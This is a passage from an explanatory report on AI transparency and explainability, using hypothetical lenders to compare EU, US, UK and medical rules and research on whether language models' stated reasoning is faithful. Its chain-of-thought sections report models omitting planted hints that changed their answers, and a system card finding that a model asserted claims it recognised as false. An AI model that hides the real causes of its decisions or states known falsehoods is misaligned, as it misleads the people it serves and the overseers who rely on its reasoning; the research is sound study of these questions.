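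Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance and that the scores only compare these ten methods with each other. A company choosing between LIME and SHAP, two of the ten, can learn something from the scores. But none of the ten methods could explain what role the system had in the bank's procedure, which an applicant can also ask about under Article 86.

### The dates, and a standard that isn't ready

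Hardly anyone has had to settle these questions yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards meant to help providers comply were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, that article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. Credit assessment is one of the uses with the December 2027 date, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

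Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from Article 13, so its starting date is less obvious. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so an applicant would find it hard to use before the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect.

The transparency standard prEN 18229-2 is meant to turn Article 13 into something an engineer can check. Transparency has moved between parts of the standard during drafting. The 2024 plan, given in *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, a project page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), put it in Part 1 with logging and human oversight. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) had it in Part 3 with human oversight. Each subject now has its own part. Part 1 covers only logging, and its public enquiry began in May 2026 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). Part 3 covers only human oversight, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, took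 comments on it until 7 October. VDE still described Part 2, which covers transparency, as a draft in November.

The standard's stated scope, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is to provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency of AI systems". Unlike most of the ISO/IEC texts on this subject, it will contain requirements, written as "shall" sentences, that a provider can meet or fail. It may also give Europe one more definition of transparency. It is intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it will probably be more useful to the loan officer than to the applicant. Following the finished standard will create a presumption of compliance only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

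### The logic involved

For an applicant in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law that has applied since 2018, currently matters more. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect somebody. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

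Nannini and colleagues described the argument in their 2023 review, and thought the wording set no baseline for what kind of explanation was due or how much was enough. They compared EU, US and UK policies from 2018 onwards with research on explanations, and found that the policies often relied on coarse notions of what an explanation is. They suggested that governments wanted explanations mostly as a tool for managing risk, and that there was no agreement on how far organisations could provide them. They feared that vague terms would let companies choose whichever explanation suited them. The AI Act was still a draft at the time, so the review describes an earlier period.

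In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what a company must tell a person about an automated assessment of their credit. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, had reached that result. The Austrian authorities agreed that she was entitled to more information than she had received but disagreed over exactly what the company had to disclose, so a Vienna court referred the question to the EU court.

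The Court held that she has a right to an explanation. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result, in a concise and intelligible form. It can't do this by sending her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the computation, because neither would be concise or intelligible to her. The right is meant to let her give her point of view and contest the decision, and a complex formula wouldn't help her do that. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

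Lender A could meet this requirement quite easily. It could tell its applicant that it considered missed payments, debt and time in the job, and that without the missed payment she would have scored 580 and got the loan. Sending her only the formula would be riskier, although the Court had complex formulas in mind and this one just adds three terms. Lender B would fail if it sent all two million parameters, but its bigger problem is that it doesn't know which principles its network actually applied.

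The word "actually" also excludes the bank's letter about low income. In the terms of TS 6254, the Court asks for a rationale, and a justification that played no part in the decision is not enough. The letter would also fail the Court's suggested test, because a higher income would not have changed the decision.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company can show the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's rights. A member state can't make a rule that trade secrets normally override those rights.

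The GDPR and Article 86 cover different decisions. The GDPR right depends on the decision being automated, though in 2023 the Court extended this to a credit score that a lender relies on heavily. Article 86 covers any decision that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it also applies when a loan officer really does think about the score before refusing. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so an applicant refused by a computer would rely on the GDPR instead. Before the AI Act became law, an opinion published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, noted that the Commission's original proposal had no right to an explanation. It questioned whether the GDPR made the new right unnecessary, but concluded that the right could still be useful.

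### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

Since the 1970s, long before anyone used neural networks for credit decisions, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

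The official commentary on Regulation B is stricter about accuracy than most of the definitions in AI standards. A lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, and must include every principal one, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness. For example, a lender must disclose the age of a car if that was a reason. ISO/IEC, by contrast, allow an explanation for an end user to prioritize comprehension over faithfulness. Under Regulation B, though, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

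The commentary even suggests how to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One method is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed, and to list the factors on which she fell furthest below their average. Suppose that people who just reached 580 on lender A's scorecard had, on average, half a missed payment, a debt ratio of 25% and five years in their job:

| Factor | Average points of people who just passed | Applicant's points | Shortfall |
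|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −20 | −40 | 20 |
| Debt ratio | −50 | −60 | 10 |
| Years in the job | +50 | +40 | 10 |

The missed payment is the first reason. This explanation is a feature attribution, and it works because each factor adds its own points. In a neural network, the effect of a missed payment depends on the rest of the form, so there may be no separate points to compare.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau addressed such models in two circulars. In May 2022, it took the position that lenders can't excuse a missing or vague reason by arguing that their algorithm is too complicated to understand. It also warned that a lender that relies on a post-hoc explanation has to be able to validate its accuracy, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. In September 2023, it warned lenders against picking the closest item from the Bureau's sample form when the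 real reason is something else. For example, if a lender cut somebody's credit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

These circulars were policy statements about existing law and never had the force of law. In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, so a lender would be unwise to cite its older guidance without checking that it is still in effect. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars. A lender whose network refused an applicant because of her postcode would still have to give that as the reason, and might then have to defend its use of postcodes under anti-discrimination law.

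### Medical devices in three countries

Transparency in medicine is mostly about safety, and patients seldom have a decision to contest. In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a short set of guiding principles. The agencies define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to relevant audiences. This is nearly the ISO definition, but it uses "degree" instead of "property", as the quality model for software does.

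The information includes the device's intended use, development and performance, and, "when available", its logic. The regulators use "logic" to mean how the device reached a result, or the basis for a decision. They define explainability as the degree to which somebody can explain that logic so that a person understands it. Explainability therefore contributes to transparency, but a device can be transparent without much of it. For example, a program that marks possible tumours on a scan might come with detailed figures on how often it misses one, for which patients and on which scanners, even if nobody can explain why it marked a particular spot.

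The principles also cover who needs the information, when and where. A radiologist may need a warning on the screen while reading a scan, while a hospital's purchasing department needs the test results months earlier. The regulators recommend basing these choices on the users and their work. The advice is sensible but not binding on manufacturers.

The difference from credit law is easy to justify. An applicant who is refused credit wants to know what to change, and she can learn this from an accurate reason. A patient can't change her scan, and she is probably better off with a device whose errors doctors know well than with one that gives a plausible reason for each result. Doctors may still want to know the device's logic when they suspect it is wrong.

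### Six kinds of explanation in the UK

The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote its guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute. It divides explanations into six types. For the bank, they might look like this:

| Type | What the bank would explain |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why it refused this applicant, in plain language |
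| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | What data it used for this decision and for training |
| Fairness | What it did to keep the system from treating people unfairly |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is |
| Impact | How it considered the effects on applicants and on society |

Only the first is an explanation under either ISO/IEC definition. ISO/IEC would put most of the others under transparency. The ICO uses "rationale" to mean the reasons that led to the decision, which is close to its meaning in TS 6254, so this word will not mislead a reader who moves between the two documents.

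The ICO also separates explanations of the process from explanations of the outcome. A fairness explanation of the process might describe how the bank tested its training data for bias, while one of the outcome would show the applicant whether people like her got similar results. The bank chooses which types to put first according to the setting, the data and what is at stake. That is practical, but it lets an organisation say little about a type of explanation it can't provide if it covers the other five in detail, so Lender B could send five excellent explanations and a sixth that is untested.

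The guidance is advice on how to comply with data protection law, not law itself. The ICO put it under review after Parliament changed the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO goes further than anything in the EU's AI Act by advising organisations to use a black-box model only after they have thought through the risks, and only with extra tools that can help explain its results to the people affected. A bank that followed this advice would have to consider whether the three-term formula was good enough before it built a network with 12,301 parameters.

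## Is a language model's account of its own reasoning an explanation?

Lender C's language model writes out its reasons before it gives a decision. This text is its stated reasoning, which researchers usually call chain of thought. Many models produce it when a user asks them to think step by step. Reasoning models produce it by default because their developers trained them to write out their working at length before they answer.

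A user can also ask a chatbot afterwards why it gave an answer, and will nearly always get a fluent reply. The model writes this reply one predicted token at a time, like all its text, and can do so without any record of how it computed the first answer. The exchange still looks like the "why did you just do that?" function at level 3 of the draft IEEE scale for users.

Reasoning that comes before the answer is more likely to be an explanation. Each time the model adds a token, it takes what it has already written as input, so a sum in the third line can change the decision in the ninth. The bank's letter-writing program had no such influence on the refusals it explained. Stated reasoning may therefore be all or part of the rationale for a decision, in the TS 6254 sense. It may also be only a justification, which supports the decision but did not influence it. A justification can be as plausible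 as a rationale, so researchers have to test for faithfulness by experiment.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test comes from Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and counted how often models acknowledged using them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports the results and repeats the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Young's version works like this:

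1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If its answer changes to the hinted one, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = influenced answers with an acknowledgement / all influenced answers

In Anthropic's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer accounts were not more trustworthy.

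Young used 498 questions. The five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt changed 10,276 answers, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. Young also used a second method to measure acknowledgement, which sometimes gave very different results.

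| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags on the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
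| Somebody got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method searched the reasoning for words such as "professor" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. If it found none, three other language models voted on whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The other method asked Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The results differ by 43 points for the professor hint, presumably because models often mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as the result of their own working. If lender C's model listed an applicant's postcode when summarising her form, but not among its reasons for refusing her, a keyword search would count that as disclosure, although the applicant would probably disagree.

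Three studies have reported different figures for how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges a cue that influenced its answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that it described the cue's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. They called the increase promising for the "explainability" of language models. Anthropic's figure was 39%, and Young's was 74.8%. Young suggests that the hints in the later study were more explicit, that the model may have changed between studies, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A supplier who quotes one of these figures as the faithfulness of DeepSeek-R1 is quoting a result for one set of hints and one judge. In all three studies, the model often left out something that had changed its answer.

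Users who see only the final answer may miss factors mentioned in the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If lender C keeps only the final answers, it may delete the only mention of a factor that mattered.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same problem using standard benchmark questions instead. One warning sign is a model giving the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and supporting it with different reasoning each time. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether Ms Reyes earns more than Ms Patel, and yes again when asked whether Ms Patel earns more than Ms Reyes. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others,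 but not entirely faithful.

### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers can occasionally compare a model's account with the circuit it used. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated that the total was near 92. Another computed the total's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, the two paths produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

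The schoolbook method is a good justification, since anyone who follows it will get 95, but it isn't the rationale, because the model used a different method. Claude also gave this account after its answer, so the account couldn't have influenced the answer. Steps that a model writes before answering can be more faithful. When the same researchers traced how Claude found the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal computation.

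These comparisons depend on somebody finding the circuit, which is difficult enough for a two-digit sum. A loan decision would involve far more.

### The argument that it isn't explainability

Barez and colleagues argue that stated reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They call it faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and it includes all the relevant causes.

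The first condition makes this definition stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's. Suppose lender C's model adds up an applicant's debts incorrectly, writes down the wrong total and rejects her because of it. The model's written reasoning accurately describes how it reached the decision, so it would be very useful to an auditor. NIST would call this reasoning an accurate explanation of a bad decision, but Barez and colleagues would have to call it unfaithful because the arithmetic is wrong.

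The other two conditions are harder to dispute, and Barez and colleagues collect examples of models failing to meet them. Researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12, so it hadn't depended on that step. Another model might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later without mentioning the change, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

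Barez and colleagues think this happens partly because a model processes many things in parallel and can often reach the same answer by several routes, while a written account presents one step after another. The account can therefore describe only some of what happened. They acknowledge that most of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought in a model or dataset, and estimated that 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model. These included 16 of 42 medical papers (38%), 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems (63%), and 1 of 4 papers on law, which is too small a sample to show anything about that field. The shares for medicine and autonomous systems are high for fields in which a mistake can kill somebody. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist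 as a static sign. The car reports no obstacles in its written reasoning, so the engineers look for a fault in the wrong place.

Some researchers reply that an unfaithful account can still be useful. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases and then support it with textbook medicine, which a doctor can check. Barez and colleagues answer that the doctor may trust the model too much and miss a systematic error. In TS 6254's terms, both sides can agree that the doctor has a justification, and the danger is that she will mistake it for the rationale. Barez and colleagues accept the use of chain of thought but want researchers to verify it before calling a model interpretable.

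### Unfaithful or incomplete?

The hint experiments count every omission as unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short account of a large computation has to leave things out, so an account that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

They first repeated the hint test on three fairly small models, and the test labelled at least 80% of the influenced cases unfaithful. They then replaced the model's reasoning in those cases with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many of their settings, and 60% of the time in one. The reasoning had affected those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

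Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. P is the probability of the hinted answer. The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote when it was given the hint but didn't mention it.

direct effect = P(hint, old reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = P(no hint, new reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning)

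Suppose P is 10% with no hint and the old reasoning. Adding only the hint raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Swapping in only the new reasoning instead raises it to 45%, an indirect effect of 35 points. In the actual experiments with the professor hint, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The written steps therefore carried part of the hint's influence and weren't just an after-the-fact justification.

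This is good evidence that an account can omit a cause and still affect the answer, but that doesn't help the applicant much. Suppose her postcode leads lender C's model to write a more negative assessment of her job, and the model then rejects her application because of that assessment. The assessment contributed to the refusal, but a letter that quotes it leaves out the postcode. American credit rules require lenders to state every principal reason, so lender C couldn't defend the letter by saying it was merely incomplete.

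Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try again. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one account mentioned the professor rose to nearly 0.9 for one model, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two. More attempts hardly helped with the other kinds of hint. They take the rise as a sign that the models' accounts were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the professor at random in 13% of its accounts would do almost as well:

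1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ = 0.89

They accept that this measure can't settle a single case, but argue that random mentions wouldn't explain why the kinds of hint differed so much. But an applicant gets only one letter, so the 13% matters more to her than the 0.89.

### Tasks that need written steps

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) defends stated reasoning on different grounds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agrees that not everything in the text can be taken at face value. But its experiments suggested that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR finds it helpful to think of the text as a scratchpad that a model can use for tasks that need a lot of memory or planning.

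The idea makes sense because a language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row without writing something down. Suppose lender C's model has to work out an applicant's balance after each of 60 irregular payments. It will probably need to write down the balances along the way. Altering the written balance for month 30 would then change the later ones, so an investigator could learn a lot from that text.

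A model could refuse someone credit because of her postcode without mentioning it, since that decision takes very little reasoning. Most of the planted hints are just as easy to use. Stated reasoning is therefore likely to be most informative about long calculations and plans, and least informative about the simple prejudices that worry a credit regulator.

How much of its reasoning a model needs to write out also changes as models improve. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compares the reasoning of frontier models on mathematics, science and programming. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra handles elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones. Those steps may be all that a mathematician wants to read, but an auditor would be able to check less of the reasoning.

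Developers also publish their own measurements, in which "unfaithful" can have another meaning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports slightly more "unfaithful thinking" from Mythos 5.1 than from Claude Opus 5, but less than from Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. The term here means behaviour in the thinking text that would surprise somebody who had seen only the model's output. The measure compares the thinking text with the output, rather than with the computation as in Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, so a model that gave the same false reason in both texts would get a good score.

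The same document has an example that supports METR's position. When instructed to make claims such as that the moon landing was faked, Mythos 5.1 sometimes complied even though it had recognised in its reasoning that the claim was false. A reader could have learned this from the reasoning but not from the answer alone.

### What a deployer could tell a regulator

Lender C could safely tell a regulator that its model wrote certain reasons before refusing an applicant, and hand over the text. To say that the model refused her for those reasons, the lender would need evidence that they caused the refusal.

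*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train language models to be consistent with their own accounts, describes a suitable check. The tester changes the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and sees whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies. For example, lender C could take 400 refusals in which the model gave high debt as the decisive reason, lower the debt on each form to an acceptable level, and run the model again. If it now approves 340 of them, its behaviour matched the stated reason in 85% of cases. The other 60 need further checks, because those applicants may have had a second problem that was enough for a refusal.

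The lender should also change details that the reasoning didn't mention. If it restores the debts, changes only the postcodes, and 50 refusals become approvals, it has found an undisclosed factor that the first test could have missed. The lender would need to run each form several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

If both tests gave good results, lender C could say: "The model wrote these reasons before its decision. When we removed the main reason from 400 similar applications, 85% of the refusals became approvals. When we changed only the postcode, 1% did." This is a weaker claim than "here is why the model refused her", but an auditor can reproduce every part of it. The lender can also run the same tests on the applicant's own form. The results would give her the kind of information that the EU Court of Justice suggested might be enough.

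*Capable yet Parsimonious* points out that the raw reasoning text is hidden in closed models, so a lender that rents one may be unable to hand over the full reasoning. The lender can still run these tests, which need only inputs and outputs.

### Records of what an agent did

An agent is a system in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as search engines and databases. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation of an agent has to cover the whole sequence of actions, since each result can affect the next step. It also argues that a model's stated reasoning is an unreliable audit record, and that this unreliability matters more for agents because people may review the explanation only after the agent has done something consequential.

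Suppose the bank's agent handles a loan application and keeps this log:

| Time | Record |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | Application arrives from Ana Reyes, born in 1988 |
| 09:03 | Agent requests her credit file and receives one for Ana Reyes, born in 1961 |
| 09:04 | Scoring tool returns 41 |
| 09:10 | Loan officer approves the refusal |
| 09:11 | Agent sends the letter |

The agent might state that the applicant has two unpaid debts and a low score. That account could be entirely faithful, because the model did rely on those facts, but the debts and score are another person's. The log shows the mistake at 09:03 and the six minutes the officer had to notice it.

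Syed and colleagues expect legal compliance for agents to depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting a chain of thought. They reason that laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act mostly concern systems and decisions, and that lawmakers didn't have a transcript of an agent's reasoning in mind. They add that there is no settled standard format for logging the information needed for this reconstruction. Regulators may still ask for both the logs and the chain of thought.

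These records, like the logs at level 2 of the IEEE scale for accident investigators, don't contain the reasons for the score of 41. But they preserve the inputs, so an investigator can change the postcode and run the tool again, which wouldn't be possible with a transcript alone. If Ms Reyes asked for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, the bank could use the log to describe the system's role, but perhaps not the main elements of the decision.

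## What do people wrongly conclude from a claim that a model is explainable?

Lender B could advertise its documented network as transparent, and lender C could advertise an open model that gives reasons for its decisions. Each claim would be true under some definition. An applicant who read either one would probably assume the lender knows why its model refuses people, but neither lender does. Real vendors and public bodies have made claims that could lead people to the same mistake, and in experiments even professional model builders have made it.

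### From documents to understanding

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* that the California AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, is mainly about making sure people know when they are dealing with AI or looking at something AI made. The act's title is accurate in one sense, since a label on a picture gives a stakeholder information about a system. But someone who hears that a chatbot complies with an AI transparency act could easily think that somebody understands how the chatbot works. Smith and colleagues would prefer to call such laws, and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, disclosure laws.

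Developers also publish model cards and system cards, which describe training data, test results and known limitations. To find out whom these documents serve, Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 who use generative AI, 94 who build it or put it into products, and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups wanted much the same things, mainly accurate output and privacy, but they differed on how much of this they were getting.

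| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard of or used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Have heard of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Think current practices reflect their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average gap between importance and availability | 35 points | 17 points | 22 points |

The last row covers 13 features, such as citations, privacy information and independent audits. For each feature, the team calculated:

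gap = average importance (0 to 100) − percentage who say their AI tool has the feature

The largest gap for users, 55 points, was for an indication of how confident the system is in its answer. Users' priorities also depended on the task. In a low-stakes scenario, only 12% chose limits on what the system should be used for as one of their three most useful features, but 44% did when the question was about health.

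The gaps measure what people believe is available, and they exclude anyone who didn't know, which for documentation was 97 of the 400. Subtracting a percentage from a rating produces an odd unit, so the comparison between groups means more than any single number. Still, a developer who publishes a system card and claims ISO transparency towards its users has a problem. The ISO definition requires somebody to communicate the information, and 71% of the users surveyed had never come across a system card.

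### From a post-hoc explanation to the mechanism

*Interpretability*, a report by the machine-learning research firm Fast Forward Labs, says that with the right tools "we can gain insight into black-box systems". That is true if "insight" means learning which inputs tend to change the output. But a manager might take it to mean that the tools examine the model's internal workings. Many of them don't, and the two loan models with identical SHAP values show how much such tools can miss.

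The charts can mislead in another way. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, warn that methods designed to explain single predictions don't give a view of the whole model, although many common tools offer one. The tools take the size of each input's attribution, ignore whether it is positive or negative, and average it over many cases. Suppose years in the job moves every applicant's score by 10 points, up for half of them and down for the rest. Postcode lowers the score of one applicant in ten by 50 points and raises everyone else's by about 5.6:

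years in the job = 10

postcode = 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5.6 ≈ 10

Both inputs get a bar of the same length. An auditor looking at the chart would have no reason to suspect that a few neighbourhoods are being excluded.

Data scientists can also trust explanations too readily. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted people's incomes and a tool for explaining it. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four participants showed any suspicion. One who saw the jump said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise, but they rated their confidence in understanding the charts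 at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because other people used them.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Those people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they didn't rate it as significantly less ready for use. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness. Some people invented explanations for the nonsensical charts, such as why a married graduate in a private-sector job would earn well. More experienced people were less inclined to approve the model based on such charts.

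### Claims that hold up

Half of those surveyed used a different kind of tool, for models that are meant to be readable from the start. A generalised additive model, or GAM, is a sum in which each part depends on one input:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years in the job)

Each function can be an irregular curve, but a chart can show it, and the charts together are the model. A vendor can fairly call a GAM interpretable, in the intrinsic sense, if it has a manageable number of meaningful inputs. People given GAM charts read them more accurately and with less mental effort than people given SHAP charts. They were also less likely to think the model was reasonable when the labels were wrong. The two groups saw different models of about equal accuracy, so part of the difference could come from the models or the design of the charts.

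But the person who talked himself into accepting the jump at age 38 was using a GAM. The chart correctly showed a jump that was in the model but not in the real world.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the study Kumar and colleagues cite for the finding that people with a clear model were worse at noticing its large mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. All versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment.

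The two-input formula was the easiest to simulate, but people who saw it didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people with the eight-input black box did. The last apartment was unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, which made its price far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

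The difference almost disappeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, which suggests that the formula had distracted people. People with a visible formula also did better in an experiment that had them estimate every price before they saw the model. A bank with a readable scorecard could easily copy both ideas by flagging unusual applications and asking the loan officer for her own view before showing her the score, which would be a better response to these results than hiding the formula.

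### From public weights to intelligibility

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, arguing for open-source AI, told the UK Parliament that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black-box problem. A 2023 letter to President Biden repeated the claim. Its signatories included the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and the firm's two founders.

Publishing a model's weights lets people inspect them, but the claim was that people can follow the logic behind a model's conclusions, and that was false. A member of Parliament who believed it would have thought that one of the main arguments for regulating AI no longer applied. Carmack later said he hadn't proofread the letter, and both he and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, admitted that the claim was wrong.

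The firm has since signed a more careful statement. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a 2026 industry letter also signed by IBM and Hugging Face, argues for open models without promising that anyone can understand them. In a passage that the software developer Willison quotes on his blog, the letter says open-weight models allow researchers and developers "to examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards". This is true, and researchers with the weights can examine much more than behaviour. A reader might still take "examine" to mean "understand", but that would hardly be the letter's fault.

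### From one behaviour to the whole model

*Interpretability as Alignment*, a paper from the company Lexsi Labs (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), argues that developers should build models whose circuits auditors can inspect. In such a model, "audit hooks enable regulators to trace decisions to internal circuits". An audit hook would be a permanent record of what happened inside the model during a decision. Auditors might use it to check that a circuit for detecting bias activates properly for every demographic group, and treat the result as evidence of compliance with anti-discrimination law.

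The claim is true of some behaviours, which researchers have traced to circuits. But a compliance officer would naturally read "decisions" as "any decision". Even if the bank's model had a bias-detection circuit that worked equally well for men and women, the postcode rule could be in another part of the network, where no test of that circuit would find it.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that tools such as activation patching don't yet scale to the largest models, and that "explanation theater", meaning a compelling story that fails under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence. Their proposal is mostly about possible future models. A salesperson who quoted the sentence about audit hooks without these caveats would misrepresent the proposal.

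A more common form of this mistake is to assume that explaining one decision means understanding the whole model. The draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 notes that a local explanation "does not try to explain the whole model". For example, a bank that can properly explain why it refused one application may not understand why it refused the next.

### What explanations do to people's decisions

All four mistakes would matter less if explanations made people better at deciding when to trust a system, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed, and much of it is discouraging.

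Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations were details supporting the answer, whether or not the model had used them, so in the terms of TS 6254 they were justifications.

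| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the team had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. They also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% said they would probably ask one if it gave only an answer, compared with 27.6% if it also gave an explanation.

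It doesn't follow that the explanations did harm overall. Every question had two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong answer was right:

answer only = (67.2 + 21.8) / 2 = 44.5% correct

with explanation = (78.2 + 17.2) / 2 = 47.7% correct

with sources = (73.4 + 31.8) / 2 = 52.6% correct

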